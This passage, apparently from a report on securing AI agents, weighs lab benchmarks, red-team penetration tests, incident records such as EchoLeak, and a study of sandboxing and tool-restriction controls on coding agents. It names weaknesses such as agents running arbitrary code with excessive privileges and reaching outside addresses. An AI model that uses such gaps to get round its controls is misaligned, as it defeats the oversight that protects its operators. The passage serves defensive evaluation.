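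Laboratory tests are the best way to find out what causes a result, because testers can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. But the tests' realism is limited. Even *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which has 50 simulated environments modelled on real services, contains only the tools, data and attackers that its designers thought of.

Red-teaming, in which skilled people attack a real system with its owner's permission, can reveal mistakes in how an organisation set it up. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports on two systems whose agents could run any code with excessive privileges, reach the whole file system and connect to outside addresses. Benchmarking the underlying models would not have revealed any of these problems. A successful attack proves that a path exists, but a red team may fail to find one only because it ran out of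 time.

Incident records show what has gone wrong in use, including accidents. They are poor evidence of how often things go wrong, because many incidents go unnoticed or unreported and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. They also rarely show which control would have helped. EchoLeak is an exception because its discoverers published each step, but they were researchers rather than attackers.

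Ideally, a defender choosing between sets of controls would have a study that ran several sets on working agents in real organisations and compared both harm and cost. Such studies are hard to find. The nearest is probably Gore's *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), which tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with and without a group of ready-made controls. The controls restricted the agents' tools, scanned add-on skills before installation, and confined the agents to a sandbox. Gore then built the same controls into a separate harness that a company could install with one command. This harness scored as well as the better of the two protected commercial agents.

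But the 23 tests checked only whether each control worked at all, and one researcher ran them on a laboratory machine. Gore didn't measure how the controls affected one another, and left out memory and communication between agents. The study shows that a company can distribute a set of controls without breaking them, but not which set to choose or how much harm any of them would prevent in daily use.
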